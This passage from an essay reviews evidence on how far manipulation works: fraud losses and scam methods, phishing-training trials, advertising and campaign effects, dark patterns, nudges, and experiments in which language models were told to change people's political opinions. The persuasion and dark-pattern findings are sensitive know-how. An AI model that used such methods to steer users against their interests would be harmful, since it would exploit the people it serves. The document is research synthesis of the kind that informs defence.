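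However, a manipulator may persuade one person and still fail because somebody else checks. In this case, after a complaint reached the FBI, its recovery team had the account frozen. A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, but the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the sending bank recalled it. In 2025, the team tried to stop transfers worth $1.16 billion in 3,900 incidents and froze 58% of the money.

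### Generic statements that seem personal

Fraudsters can also appear to know much more about someone than they do. In 1948 the American psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later handed each a description of their character. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. They had all received the same description, which Forer took largely from an astrology book. The tendency to see a general description as a personal one is now called the Forer effect.

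It works because some statements are true of almost everyone but still feel private. Most people who read "you sometimes regret things you said in anger" can think of an example, which makes the statement feel specific. If a statement is true of 95% of people, a stranger who makes it will nearly always be right, so its accuracy is almost no evidence of the stranger's insight. If eight such statements were independent, all eight would be true of about 66% of people.

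Forer's students had taken a test and were hearing from their teacher, so they had some reason to expect an accurate description. They only rated it, so the experiment doesn't measure how many would have paid for another reading or followed the psychologist's advice.

A cold reader starts with no information about the client, makes vague guesses and watches how the client reacts. The reader follows up a nod with a more detailed guess on the same subject and quickly drops any guess that gets a blank look. Clients often supply the important facts themselves and later remember them as things the reader knew.

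A stage medium also benefits from a large audience. Suppose she tells 300 people that she senses an older man whose name begins with J. If 5% of people have lost a relative who fits, on average 15 people in the hall will recognise him, and one of them will raise a hand. Fraudsters can use the same method by emailing a million strangers about "your recent order", many of whom will have ordered something recently.

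### Reported losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud accounted for about $17.7 billion of those losses. The table gives the figures for six common types of crime. The average loss is the reported losses divided by the number of complaints.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
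|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Technical support fraud | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |

Phishing, which uses messages that imitate a real organisation to get passwords or other information, accounted for 19% of all complaints but only 1% of the losses. These figures probably understate its importance, because the FBI assigns each complaint to a single type, and a phishing email that led to a fraudulent bank transfer may be counted as business email compromise. But the difference is so large that phishing, the most common method, is unlikely to cause the largest losses.

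People aged 60 or over reported losing $7.7 billion, or about $38,000 per complaint, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties. Older people generally have more savings to lose, so their larger losses don't show that they are easier to deceive.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, publishes its own figures. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion, about half of it to investment scams. Much of the recent growth in losses came from people who lost at least $100,000. The FTC's database includes reports from IC3, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

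### How many people click

These figures don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many people the criminals contacted. Employers can measure one by sending their staff imitation phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Between January and October 2023, the hospital system sent eight monthly emails to each of 19,789 employees, using ten different messages.

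The share of recipients who clicked the link varied greatly between messages. About 1.8% clicked in an email about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about a change to the holiday policy. Only 7.6% clicked in an email about enrolling for staff benefits, even though the subject was similar to the holiday policy. These are percentages of all recipients, including those who never opened the email. The messages relied on facts about employees in general, for example that they take holidays, park cars and receive shared documents.

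In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the end of the eight months, 56% had clicked at least once, about 26% at least twice and 3.5% at least four times, and one person had clicked every time.

The results also show that the vulnerability was widespread. If the same people had clicked every month, the total would have stayed at about 31%, the rate for the most successful message. If everyone had been equally likely to click and each month's result had been independent, the total would have been about 65%. The actual total was 56%, much closer to the second case. Some employees were more vulnerable than others, but most of those who ignored one message were still vulnerable to later ones.

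Even a typical message is very effective if the attacker needs only one employee to click, no matter which. With a 10% click rate, the earlier formula for many targets gives a more than 99% chance that at least one of 50 people will click. An attacker who wants a particular employee to click is less likely to succeed, but the 56% figure suggests they would still do so more often than not within eight attempts.

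Real attackers face obstacles that the experiment removed. The hospital had set its email system to let the imitation messages through. During two months of the experiment, a mistake in these settings caused the system to quarantine nearly all the messages sent to one group of employees. The experiment also counted clicks, which take little effort, and most emails about a holiday policy are genuine. Many people who clicked might have become suspicious if the next page had asked for a password.

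Employees can also protect each other by reporting suspicious messages to the security team. An attacker who messages more people is more likely to find a victim, but also more likely to be discovered, since one report is enough to alert the organisation. That report may still come after the first clicks. The share of recipients who report a message, called the report rate, is separate from the click rate, since someone can click a link and then report it. Ho and colleagues' data cover clicks but not reports.

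### Whether training helps

If people fell for phishing mainly because they didn't know about it, training should prevent much of the harm. The hospital randomly assigned its employees to five groups. Those in the control group who clicked a link saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups who clicked saw a lesson about phishing. The lesson was either a page of text or an interactive exercise, and it was either general or about the message they had just received.

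Across the ten messages, the trained groups' click rates averaged 1.7 percentage points below the control group's average of about 13.8%, so training prevented roughly one click in eight. Training made almost no difference for the holiday message, where 31.0% of the control group clicked, compared with between 29.9% and 32.0% of the trained groups. The gap between the most and least successful messages was 29 percentage points, about 17 times the average effect of training. An attacker who tests several messages and keeps the best one could easily raise the click rate by more than training lowers it.

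Ho and colleagues also examined the mandatory annual security course. Employees who had completed it in the previous month clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year earlier. The experiment did not randomise when employees took the course, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups.

The effect was small partly because few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw a lesson, and typically about 10% of recipients clicked in a given month. More than half of lesson visits lasted less than ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter of the lessons. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but people who choose to finish a lesson may already be more careful, so the lesson may not have caused the difference.

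Other trials have produced similar or worse results. In the largest that Ho and colleagues describe, Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees of one organisation for 15 months, and those who received training clicked more often than the rest. In a smaller study, Lain's team found that training helped a little, but no more than emails that only warned people about the consequences of failing future tests. An earlier randomised experiment by Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference after three rounds.

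Laboratory studies, and workplace studies without a control group, have been more encouraging. But without a control group, researchers can think staff have improved when the test email was just less convincing. This is a serious problem, because click rates at the hospital could change more than tenfold between messages. The randomised trials are better evidence that short lessons of the usual kind do little. They don't show that people can't learn to resist phishing, because most employees barely looked at the material.

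### What the records leave out

Fraud statistics record people who noticed a crime and reported it. Suppose two frauds each have 1,000 victims, all of whom complain, but one fraudster contacted 10,000 people and the other 100 million. Their success rates are 10% and 0.001%, but the complaints would look the same. Someone who reads only about the victims could easily conclude that both methods were very effective.

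According to the FTC, 38% of people who reported a fraud in 2024 said they had lost money, up from 27% in 2023. Neither figure measures how often fraud attempts succeed, because most people who delete a suspicious text message don't report it. The percentage can also rise because fewer people report failed attempts, even if fraudsters have become no more persuasive.

The records leave out most successes too. The FTC cites research that found only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Adjusting for unreported cases, it estimates that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, compared with about $12.5 billion in reported losses. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), by the advocacy group Consumer Federation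 of America, gives an estimate for 2025 that is about seven times the FBI's total. Both estimates depend heavily on assumptions about people who never reported their losses.

Victims who don't report the crime probably differ from those who do. Someone who agreed to help a stranger move illegal money may be afraid to call the police, as the dishonesty principle predicts. Victims of sexual blackmail may be too ashamed to report it. Others don't yet know they are being defrauded. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% were unaware of the scam.

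We therefore can't use the loss figures to estimate how easily an average person can be deceived. But they do show, as laboratory games with stakes of a few cents could not, that fraudsters can persuade some people to act very much against their own interests. Among the people the FBI reached in time, one was about to withdraw $750,000 from a retirement account and another was selling her house to invest $500,000.

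### Close attention to one victim

The largest losses come from frauds that take a long time. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than a third of all losses reported to the FBI. It often begins with a text message, an advertisement or a conversation on a dating app. The fraudster moves the conversation to a private messaging service, perhaps introduces the victim to a group of supposed experts, and recommends a fake trading platform. The platform displays invented profits and offers loans to encourage larger investments. When victims try to withdraw their money, the fraudster demands taxes and fees. Some victims later hear from people offering to recover their money, which is often another scam.

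The method resembles that of the money-maximising adversary in the trust game, which also encouraged people with early gains before taking their money. But the fraudster can display fake returns instead of paying real ones. Both control much of the feedback their victims receive and can respond to each hesitation.

Such a fraud is only partly a crude method. The first message may go to thousands of people, and those who answer select themselves, as in Herley's model of the Nigerian scam. After that, a scammer talks to the victim over a long period and can learn about their savings, family and worries. Criminal organisations presumably pay for this work because individual attention brings in much more money than a single message would, which suggests that a few general tricks are not always enough.

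Even this attention falls far short of exact prediction. The FBI reports that criminal groups in Southeast Asia force victims of human trafficking to do this work, so much of it can't require exceptional insight. It is less clear how much the workers rely on scripts and how much on their own judgement.

The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim that crude methods suffice. They are enough to find some victims in a large population, and they can get many people to do something small and routine, such as clicking a link. Getting larger sums usually requires either timely information about the victim's affairs, as in the Missouri case, or a long conversation. A defender of the unpredictability objection can fairly point out that investment fraudsters concentrate on people who have already answered them. Fraud records give no reason to think that the same methods would persuade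 a person chosen in advance to give up their savings. Even a skilled fraudster might need many attempts to do that, and most people who refuse would never appear in the records.

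## Field trials of advertising, interface design and nudges

In field trials, researchers record what happens to everyone who sees an advertisement or a web page, including the people who don't respond, whereas fraud records leave out most of the people who refused. Companies, political campaigns and governments have run such trials on millions of people. Most of the messages they tested had very small effects, and the largest effects came from changing the screen or form on which people made a choice.

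### Advertising

Advertisers have professional help, large budgets and detailed data about their customers, but many can't tell whether their advertising works. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million in total on online advertisements. In the median experiment, the confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a firm that estimated it had broken even might have lost half its money or made a 50% profit.

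An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), explains why with figures from a typical retailer. The campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit. Average spending during the campaign is $7 per person, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. To earn a 25% return, the advertisements must raise average spending by 35 cents.

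Detecting a difference of 35 cents against that much variation takes about 720,000 people in each group, by the same kind of calculation used earlier to compare two messages. Finding out whether the campaign made a profit takes 25 times as many, or about 18 million per group. This is because the campaign breaks even if it raises spending by 28 cents, so the difference between a 25% return and none is only 7 cents. Of the 25 experiments, only three were large enough to distinguish reliably between a 50% return and breaking even, and none could do so for a 10% return. Most of these firms therefore could not have relied on trial and error to find their most profitable advertisements.

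Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't reliably measures its effect only if a random process decided who saw it, because advertisers choose audiences who are already likely to buy. Lewis and Rao quote an article in which the president of a measurement company recommended this comparison and reported a 300% improvement. Lewis and Rao found the figure hard to believe because it implied that advertising space should cost at least ten times as much as it did.

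Their argument concerns large, established firms and may not apply to small firms or new products. Advertising may still work, since the argument shows only that its effects are usually too small for most firms to measure.

In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated the effects of television advertising for 288 American brands of packaged goods, including beer and soft drinks. Firms buy most airtime in bulk and long in advance, so exactly when and where an advertisement appears is partly a matter of luck. The researchers used this variation in place of a randomised trial. They compared sales in the same store at different times, allowing for seasons and national trends. As a check, they also compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, and got almost the same results.

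Shapiro and colleagues measured each brand's advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% increase in advertising. The median was 0.014, so doubling a typical brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. For two thirds of the brands, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reviews of earlier studies had found average elasticities above 0.15, roughly ten times the new median. The researchers suggest that journals may have favoured studies with large effects. Randomised experiments from the 1980s, which were probably free of that bias, had found an average of 0.05.

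Most of this advertising lost money. If a manufacturer's margin is 30%, the median brand lost 88 cents of every dollar it spent in a given week, and only 12% of brands made a profit on that spending. About a third of brands seem to have earned more from their whole advertising schedule than they would have by never advertising, although for most brands the estimates are too imprecise to tell a gain from a loss. Shapiro and colleagues think firms may keep advertising because managers are mistaken about what it achieves, or fear for their jobs if anyone shows that it is unprofitable.

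These results give some support to the unpredictability objection. Well-funded professionals repeated their messages to millions of people for years and barely changed what those people bought. However, the brands were already familiar, so most viewers had probably decided long before whether they liked the products.

### A small effect on a large audience

A persuader can profit from an effect far too small to matter to any one person. In an example from Lewis and Rao, showing someone an advertisement costs half a cent, and each extra customer brings in $30 of profit. The advertiser breaks even if one person in 6,000 buys because of the advertisement.

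Suppose that the advertisement does slightly better and persuades one person in 4,000, an average effect of 0.025 percentage points, and that the advertiser shows it once to 60 million people.

- The advertisements cost 60,000,000 × $0.005 = $300,000.
- They produce 60,000,000 / 4,000 = 15,000 extra customers.
- Those customers bring in 15,000 × $30 = $450,000, which leaves $150,000 after paying for the advertisements.

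The advertisement did not cause the other 59,985,000 people who saw it to buy the product. If 1% of people would have bought the product anyway, an experiment would need about 2.5 million people in each group to detect the effect reliably.

The same effect would be useless for many other purposes. Among 5 million voters, for example, one in 4,000 is 1,250 people, which would change the result only if the election were extremely close.

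### Political campaigns

Campaigns in American general elections seem to change few votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. They also ran nine experiments with the political organisation Working America. These provided ten times as much evidence on personal contact as all earlier experiments combined, and also found an average effect of zero.

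Although the average effect was zero, Kalla and Broockman found effects in two rare circumstances. In the first, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding voters it could persuade. In the second, a campaign contacted people long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had faded by the time people voted. Many campaigns test messages by surveying people soon after they see an advertisement, so these tests could select advertisements whose effects don't last.

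Campaigns can also use experiments to decide whom to approach. Kalla and Broockman's summary for non-specialists, *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), describes how Working America used early trials to find groups of voters who responded to its canvassers. Follow-up studies showed that these groups stayed persuadable until election day. In one state, choosing voters this way gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them by polls, experience and intuition.

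That is a large effect for politics, but the campaign needed about 18 conversations to gain each extra vote. It also had to run rigorous experiments first, because professionals relying on their judgement had not identified the right voters.

### Matching advertisements to personality

If most advertisements do little because they are the same for everyone, personalisation, or fitting a message to data about its recipient, might make them more effective. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested a simple version with three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used earlier data to find which Facebook pages extraverts and introverts tended to like, then showed advertisements to people who liked those pages, without testing their personalities.

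In the largest campaign, for an online beauty shop, women saw an advertisement written for either extraverts or introverts. Those who saw the version matching their presumed personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something as those who saw the mismatched one.

The campaign reached about 3.1 million women, and 390 of them, or about one in 8,000, bought something. If equal numbers saw matched and mismatched advertisements, matching gained roughly one extra customer for every 19,000 women. This could be worthwhile because matching adds little to the cost of an advertisement, but it is far less power over individuals than people sometimes attribute to psychological targeting.

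Even this effect may not be real. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity* that Facebook had not randomly assigned people to the advertisements. Its software chose who within each audience saw an advertisement, partly by predicting who was likely to respond, so the women who saw the matched version might have been more likely to buy anyway. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results across all three campaigns.

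Given this objection, nobody can be confident how much of the difference matching caused, though it may have caused some. Lewis and Rao's calculations make the problem look serious, since even a slight difference between the two audiences could easily be larger than the true effect of an advertisement.

### Dark patterns

Companies can also influence people through the design of their websites. Dark patterns are designs that steer users against their own interests or wishes, for example by hiding the button that cancels a subscription. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) measured how well they work. The researchers told participants in an online survey that they had been signed up for a data protection plan, which would be free for six months and then cost a monthly fee unless they declined it.

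The control group could accept or decline with one click. The mild version labelled acceptance as the recommended choice and made people click through extra screens to refuse. The aggressive version also made them wait while they read about identity theft, and then asked them a confusing question. According to slides that Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy regulator, 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of people who saw the mild version and 42% who saw the aggressive one. The last two figures fall to 25% and 37% if we count people who quit the experiment partway through as refusals.

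The mild version had an average effect of about 15 percentage points, hundreds of times that of a barely profitable advertisement. It didn't seem to annoy people, but the aggressive version caused a backlash, so a company that wants to keep its customers may prefer the mild one.

These figures may overstate what would happen if people expected to pay. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* that changing the plan's price had little or no effect on how many people accepted it, which suggests that participants didn't think the cost was real. The researchers' own trial in 2022 used a more realistic offer. British participants thought they were being paid to review the website of a new investment service called BeanStocks. Afterwards, a window invited them to invest at least £10. Those who accepted went to a payment page, where they could choose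 an amount or cancel. The researchers told them the truth before they entered any card details.

| Design of the offer | Accepted the offer | Chose an amount to invest |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with a red button to reject | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Reject button in pale grey | 70.5% | 15.1% |
| Two screens with no reject button, only "accept" or "more information" | 61.3% | 9.6% |
| Wording that shamed people for refusing | 55.4% | 11.3% |

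Changing the colour of one button raised acceptance by almost 22 percentage points. Removing the button from the first two screens had a smaller effect, perhaps because people noticed and resented its absence.

The grey button raised the share of people who accepted the offer by 21.7 percentage points. It raised the share who went on to choose an amount to invest by 7.2 points, about a third as much. Zac and colleagues conclude that having to pay makes dark patterns less effective. But the smaller effect still nearly doubled the share of people who chose an amount, from 7.9% to 15.1%, and a company would care more about that than about clicks. Of the three dark patterns, only the grey button had a clear effect at this stage. The effect of the shaming words was on the edge of statistical significance, and that of the missing button could easily have been chance.

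The payment page helped people because it gave them a second chance to think. Zac and colleagues expect dark patterns to work best when a company already has a customer's card details, because one click can then complete the purchase. Their trial also has weaknesses, since it left out anyone who didn't ask to see the offer, and people who had just spent 15 to 20 minutes reviewing a website may have been unusually interested in the product.

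Some designs have no effect. In their second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that messages urging people to act immediately did not increase sales, while hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked especially well. *Dark patterns in online shopping* describes an experiment by Nouwens and colleagues on website requests to collect personal data. Whether the request blocked the page or appeared in a banner made no difference to consent, but removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. The experiment had only 40 participants.

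Dark patterns also seem to work on many kinds of people. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that people with less education were more vulnerable to mild dark patterns, but Zac and colleagues found only weak evidence that age, income or education mattered. They cite research by Stango and Zinman in which the median American consumer showed 10 of the 17 biases tested. In Herley's model of fraud, widely shared weaknesses like these put people at greater risk.

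Companies use such designs on a very large scale. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle FTC allegations that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The FTC estimated that about 35 million people were affected. That estimate doesn't show how many of them would have subscribed or stayed if the pages had been clear, so it isn't a measure of the designs' average effect.

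### Nudges

Governments use some of the same methods, usually to help people. These nudges include reminders, simpler forms and defaults. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 400 results from over 200 studies. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, meaning that the average outcome with a nudge was better than the average without one by 0.43 times the typical spread of individual outcomes. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who received a nudge with this effect would do better than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the nudge did nothing.

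Mertens and colleagues found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful studies and leave out failures. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in a reply called *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*. They combined several statistical corrections for missing studies and got an average effect of only 0.04. With an effect that size, a person who received the nudge would do better than one who didn't about 51% of the time.

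These corrections are partly guesswork, because nobody can observe the missing studies. The average also combines many different interventions, and Maier and colleagues accept that some of them may work. But someone who read only the published studies would probably greatly overestimate how well nudges work.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of this guesswork in *RCTs to Scale*. They obtained the results of every trial, including unpublished ones, run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 percentage points in a comparison group of trials from academic journals.

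DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap. A small trial's result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is large, so if journals favour significant results, the small trials they publish will tend to overestimate the effect. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges.

The average effect of 1.4 percentage points is good evidence that crude methods can work at scale, because the trials were large and the average includes those that failed. If an agency sent a nudge with this effect to 23 million people, about 320,000 more would respond. The effect is much larger than that of most advertising, but agencies were often asking people to do something easy or useful, such as returning a form.

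Most of these government trials changed the wording or design of a letter or email, and few changed a default. In the meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues, interventions that changed the structure of the choice, including defaults, had an average effect of 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 for those that only provided information. After their correction, Maier and colleagues found that the evidence was inconclusive for structural changes and pointed against any average effect for information.

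### Why controlling the choice achieves more than a message

Before a message changes what someone does, the person has to notice it, find it convincing, remember it and act on it. Suppose 30% of recipients notice an advertisement, 10% of those become interested and half of the interested people buy. Then only 1.5% of recipients buy, and some of them would have done so anyway. Rival companies' messages may also cancel some of the effect.

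A default avoids most of these steps. Suppose a share *k* of people keep whatever option somebody has set in advance, and everyone else chooses what they want. If a share *s* of both groups want a service, the share who end up with it is

(1 − *k*)*s* when people have to opt in

(1 − *k*)*s* + *k* when people have to opt out

Switching from opt-in to opt-out raises the share of people who get the service by *k*, the share who keep the default, regardless of how many want the service. If 10% want it and 30% keep the default, 7% get it under opt-in and 37% under opt-out. The company doesn't have to persuade anyone or know who will keep the default.

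*k* depends on what is at stake and how much effort it takes to change the setting. People are more likely to leave a box ticked when they don't care about the result, or when changing it means a long phone call. Fewer leave it ticked if they see that it will cost them £500. Dark patterns increase *k* by making refusal slower or harder to find, and a payment page reduces it by making people decide again.

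Interfaces also reach people at a better time than advertisements do. A button appears while someone is making a decision, but an advertisement may reach them days before they next go shopping. Interfaces are also harder to ignore, because people have to deal with a website's pages in order to use it.

The trials somewhat exaggerate the advantage of interface design over advertising. Experiments on web pages usually record a single click, and someone who clicks by mistake may cancel the next day. The advertising studies measure purchases, often over weeks. The people in the interface experiments were also already looking at the offer, and most advertisements never get anyone that far.

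Like the steering experiments, these methods require control of the place where people choose. A stranger with a mailing list doesn't have that control, and even a shop has it only on its own pages. The shop can add insurance to the basket of everyone who buys a phone, but it has to rely on advertising to get people to visit.

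## Persuasion experiments with language models

Unlike a letter or an advertisement, a language model can ask people what they think and reply to their objections. In recent experiments, conversations of about ten minutes have moved people's political opinions by roughly 10 percentage points on average. Most of the experiments support a simple explanation, that the models produce a lot of information very quickly and need little data about the person they are talking to. Another possible explanation is that the models work out what will persuade each person, which would make individual prediction more important than the evidence so far suggests.

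### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tried to measure each possible cause of persuasion separately. They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The three experiments covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right, and 19 models, some small enough to run on a laptop. Participants could stop after two turns, but the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

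A typical conversation moved opinions by about 9 percentage points. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant, so they could estimate how much each added to the effect.

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a fixed 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
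| A later version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most promising of several replies | 2.3 (open models), 0.6 (commercial models) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Data about the participant | 0.4 |

The fixed message could not respond to the reader, yet it had about 70% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o and about two thirds with GPT-4.5. The rest of the conversations' effect may have come from answering people's individual objections. But a conversation also takes longer and contains more text, so the comparison doesn't show how much the answers contributed.

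When the researchers trained models for conversation in the same way, the larger ones were more persuasive. Among commercial models, whose developers each use their own training methods, size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers' fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. The training a company gives a model after its initial training can therefore affect persuasiveness more than the model's size does.

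Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training models to persuade. Teaching them to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no measurable effect on persuasion. The researchers had more success when they trained a second model, on more than 56,000 conversations, to predict how persuasive each possible reply would be. At every turn, the first model wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 to 9 percentage points, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. This method does involve prediction, but the second model only has to rank a dozen or so replies, and the method's largest average gain was no bigger than the gain from telling a model to use facts.

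The researchers compared eight sets of instructions. The one that emphasised facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that depend on understanding the listener, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than this basic instruction. Moral reframing connects a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing starts by drawing out the listener's views.

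To find out why facts helped, the researchers counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 percentage points. The later GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when it was told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

Personalisation added much less, an average of 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. In the simplest method, the model saw the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. The others also used nine facts about the participant, such as age, education and party, to train the persuader or to help the second model choose replies. By the same fitted line, training a model with slightly less than twice as much computation would also add 0.43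 points.

### Personal data and microtargeting

Personalisation aimed at individuals or narrow groups is also called microtargeting. The best-known evidence that language models are good at it comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 participants debate either another person or GPT-4 in short online debates. Only some of these opponents received sociodemographic data about the participant.

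When GPT-4 had personal data, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the cases where one did better than the other. Participants' odds of agreeing more strongly after the debate were 81.2% higher than with human opponents (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). But this comparison changes two things at once, replacing a person with GPT-4 and adding personal data.

To isolate the effect of personal data, we have to compare GPT-4 with and without it. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a statistically significant difference. Their *Author Correction* (September 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference is no longer significant (*P* = 0.07). Personal data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the experiment is compatible with a large benefit and with none.

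An earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), reported that GPT-4 without personal data had no statistically significant lead over people. This doesn't show that the data made the difference, because the lead with data can be significant and the lead without it not, even when the gap between them is small enough to be chance.

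Other results on personalisation are mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment by Hackenburg and others in which fitting a model's arguments to people's party loyalties gave no consistent benefit. It also describes political advertisements tailored to personality that people rated as slightly more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and others in which a model's messages were significantly more persuasive when fitted to psychological profiles than when general. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that researchers may disagree partly because they define and carry out personalisation differently. There is also little evidence, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

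The persuasion survey points out that a persuader with personal data has more options than one without it, so it is more useful to ask which kinds of personalisation help, and by how much. The gains so far may be small because the data contains little useful information, or because current models use it badly. The digital twin results described earlier suggest that poor use of the data is at least part of the problem, because models given hundreds of facts about each person could barely tell those people apart.

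These experiments also test only the effect of personal data that the model receives from outside the conversation. They show that a persuader can do nearly as well without such data, but not that attention to the individual is useless, since the model can still read what a participant types and respond to it.

### Language models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI persuaders with people who had strong reasons to do well. Its four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, all instructed to use facts and evidence, and the control group chatted with a model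 about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average effect of the humans (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy questions, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. The tournament's top performers came from 1,154 people who competed over four rounds.

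The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters. During two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's opinion, and could look up what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1 percentage point, which could have been chance. Compared with the AI's results in the same experiment, they had been 6.0 points behind before the coaching and were 4.1 points behind after it. (The lead of 4.6 points in the table uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

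The researchers also estimated each person's effect, in case a few individuals were exceptionally persuasive. None of the 318 estimates, which include two for each coached debater, was higher than the AI's average.

The AI also had a statistically significant lead in 45 of 49 overlapping groups of participants, defined by demographic, political and psychological characteristics. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. These figures are the shares of people who switched sides, not average effects, but they suggest that one general strategy can work on a large share of people who disagree, at least on questions like these.

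### Throughput

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI therefore had much higher throughput (the amount of text or number of claims a persuader produces in a given time).

To test whether this explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it to 92 seconds per reply and adjusted its instructions each day until its replies averaged about 55 words. Its effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, and the difference between it and the coached debaters was now 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

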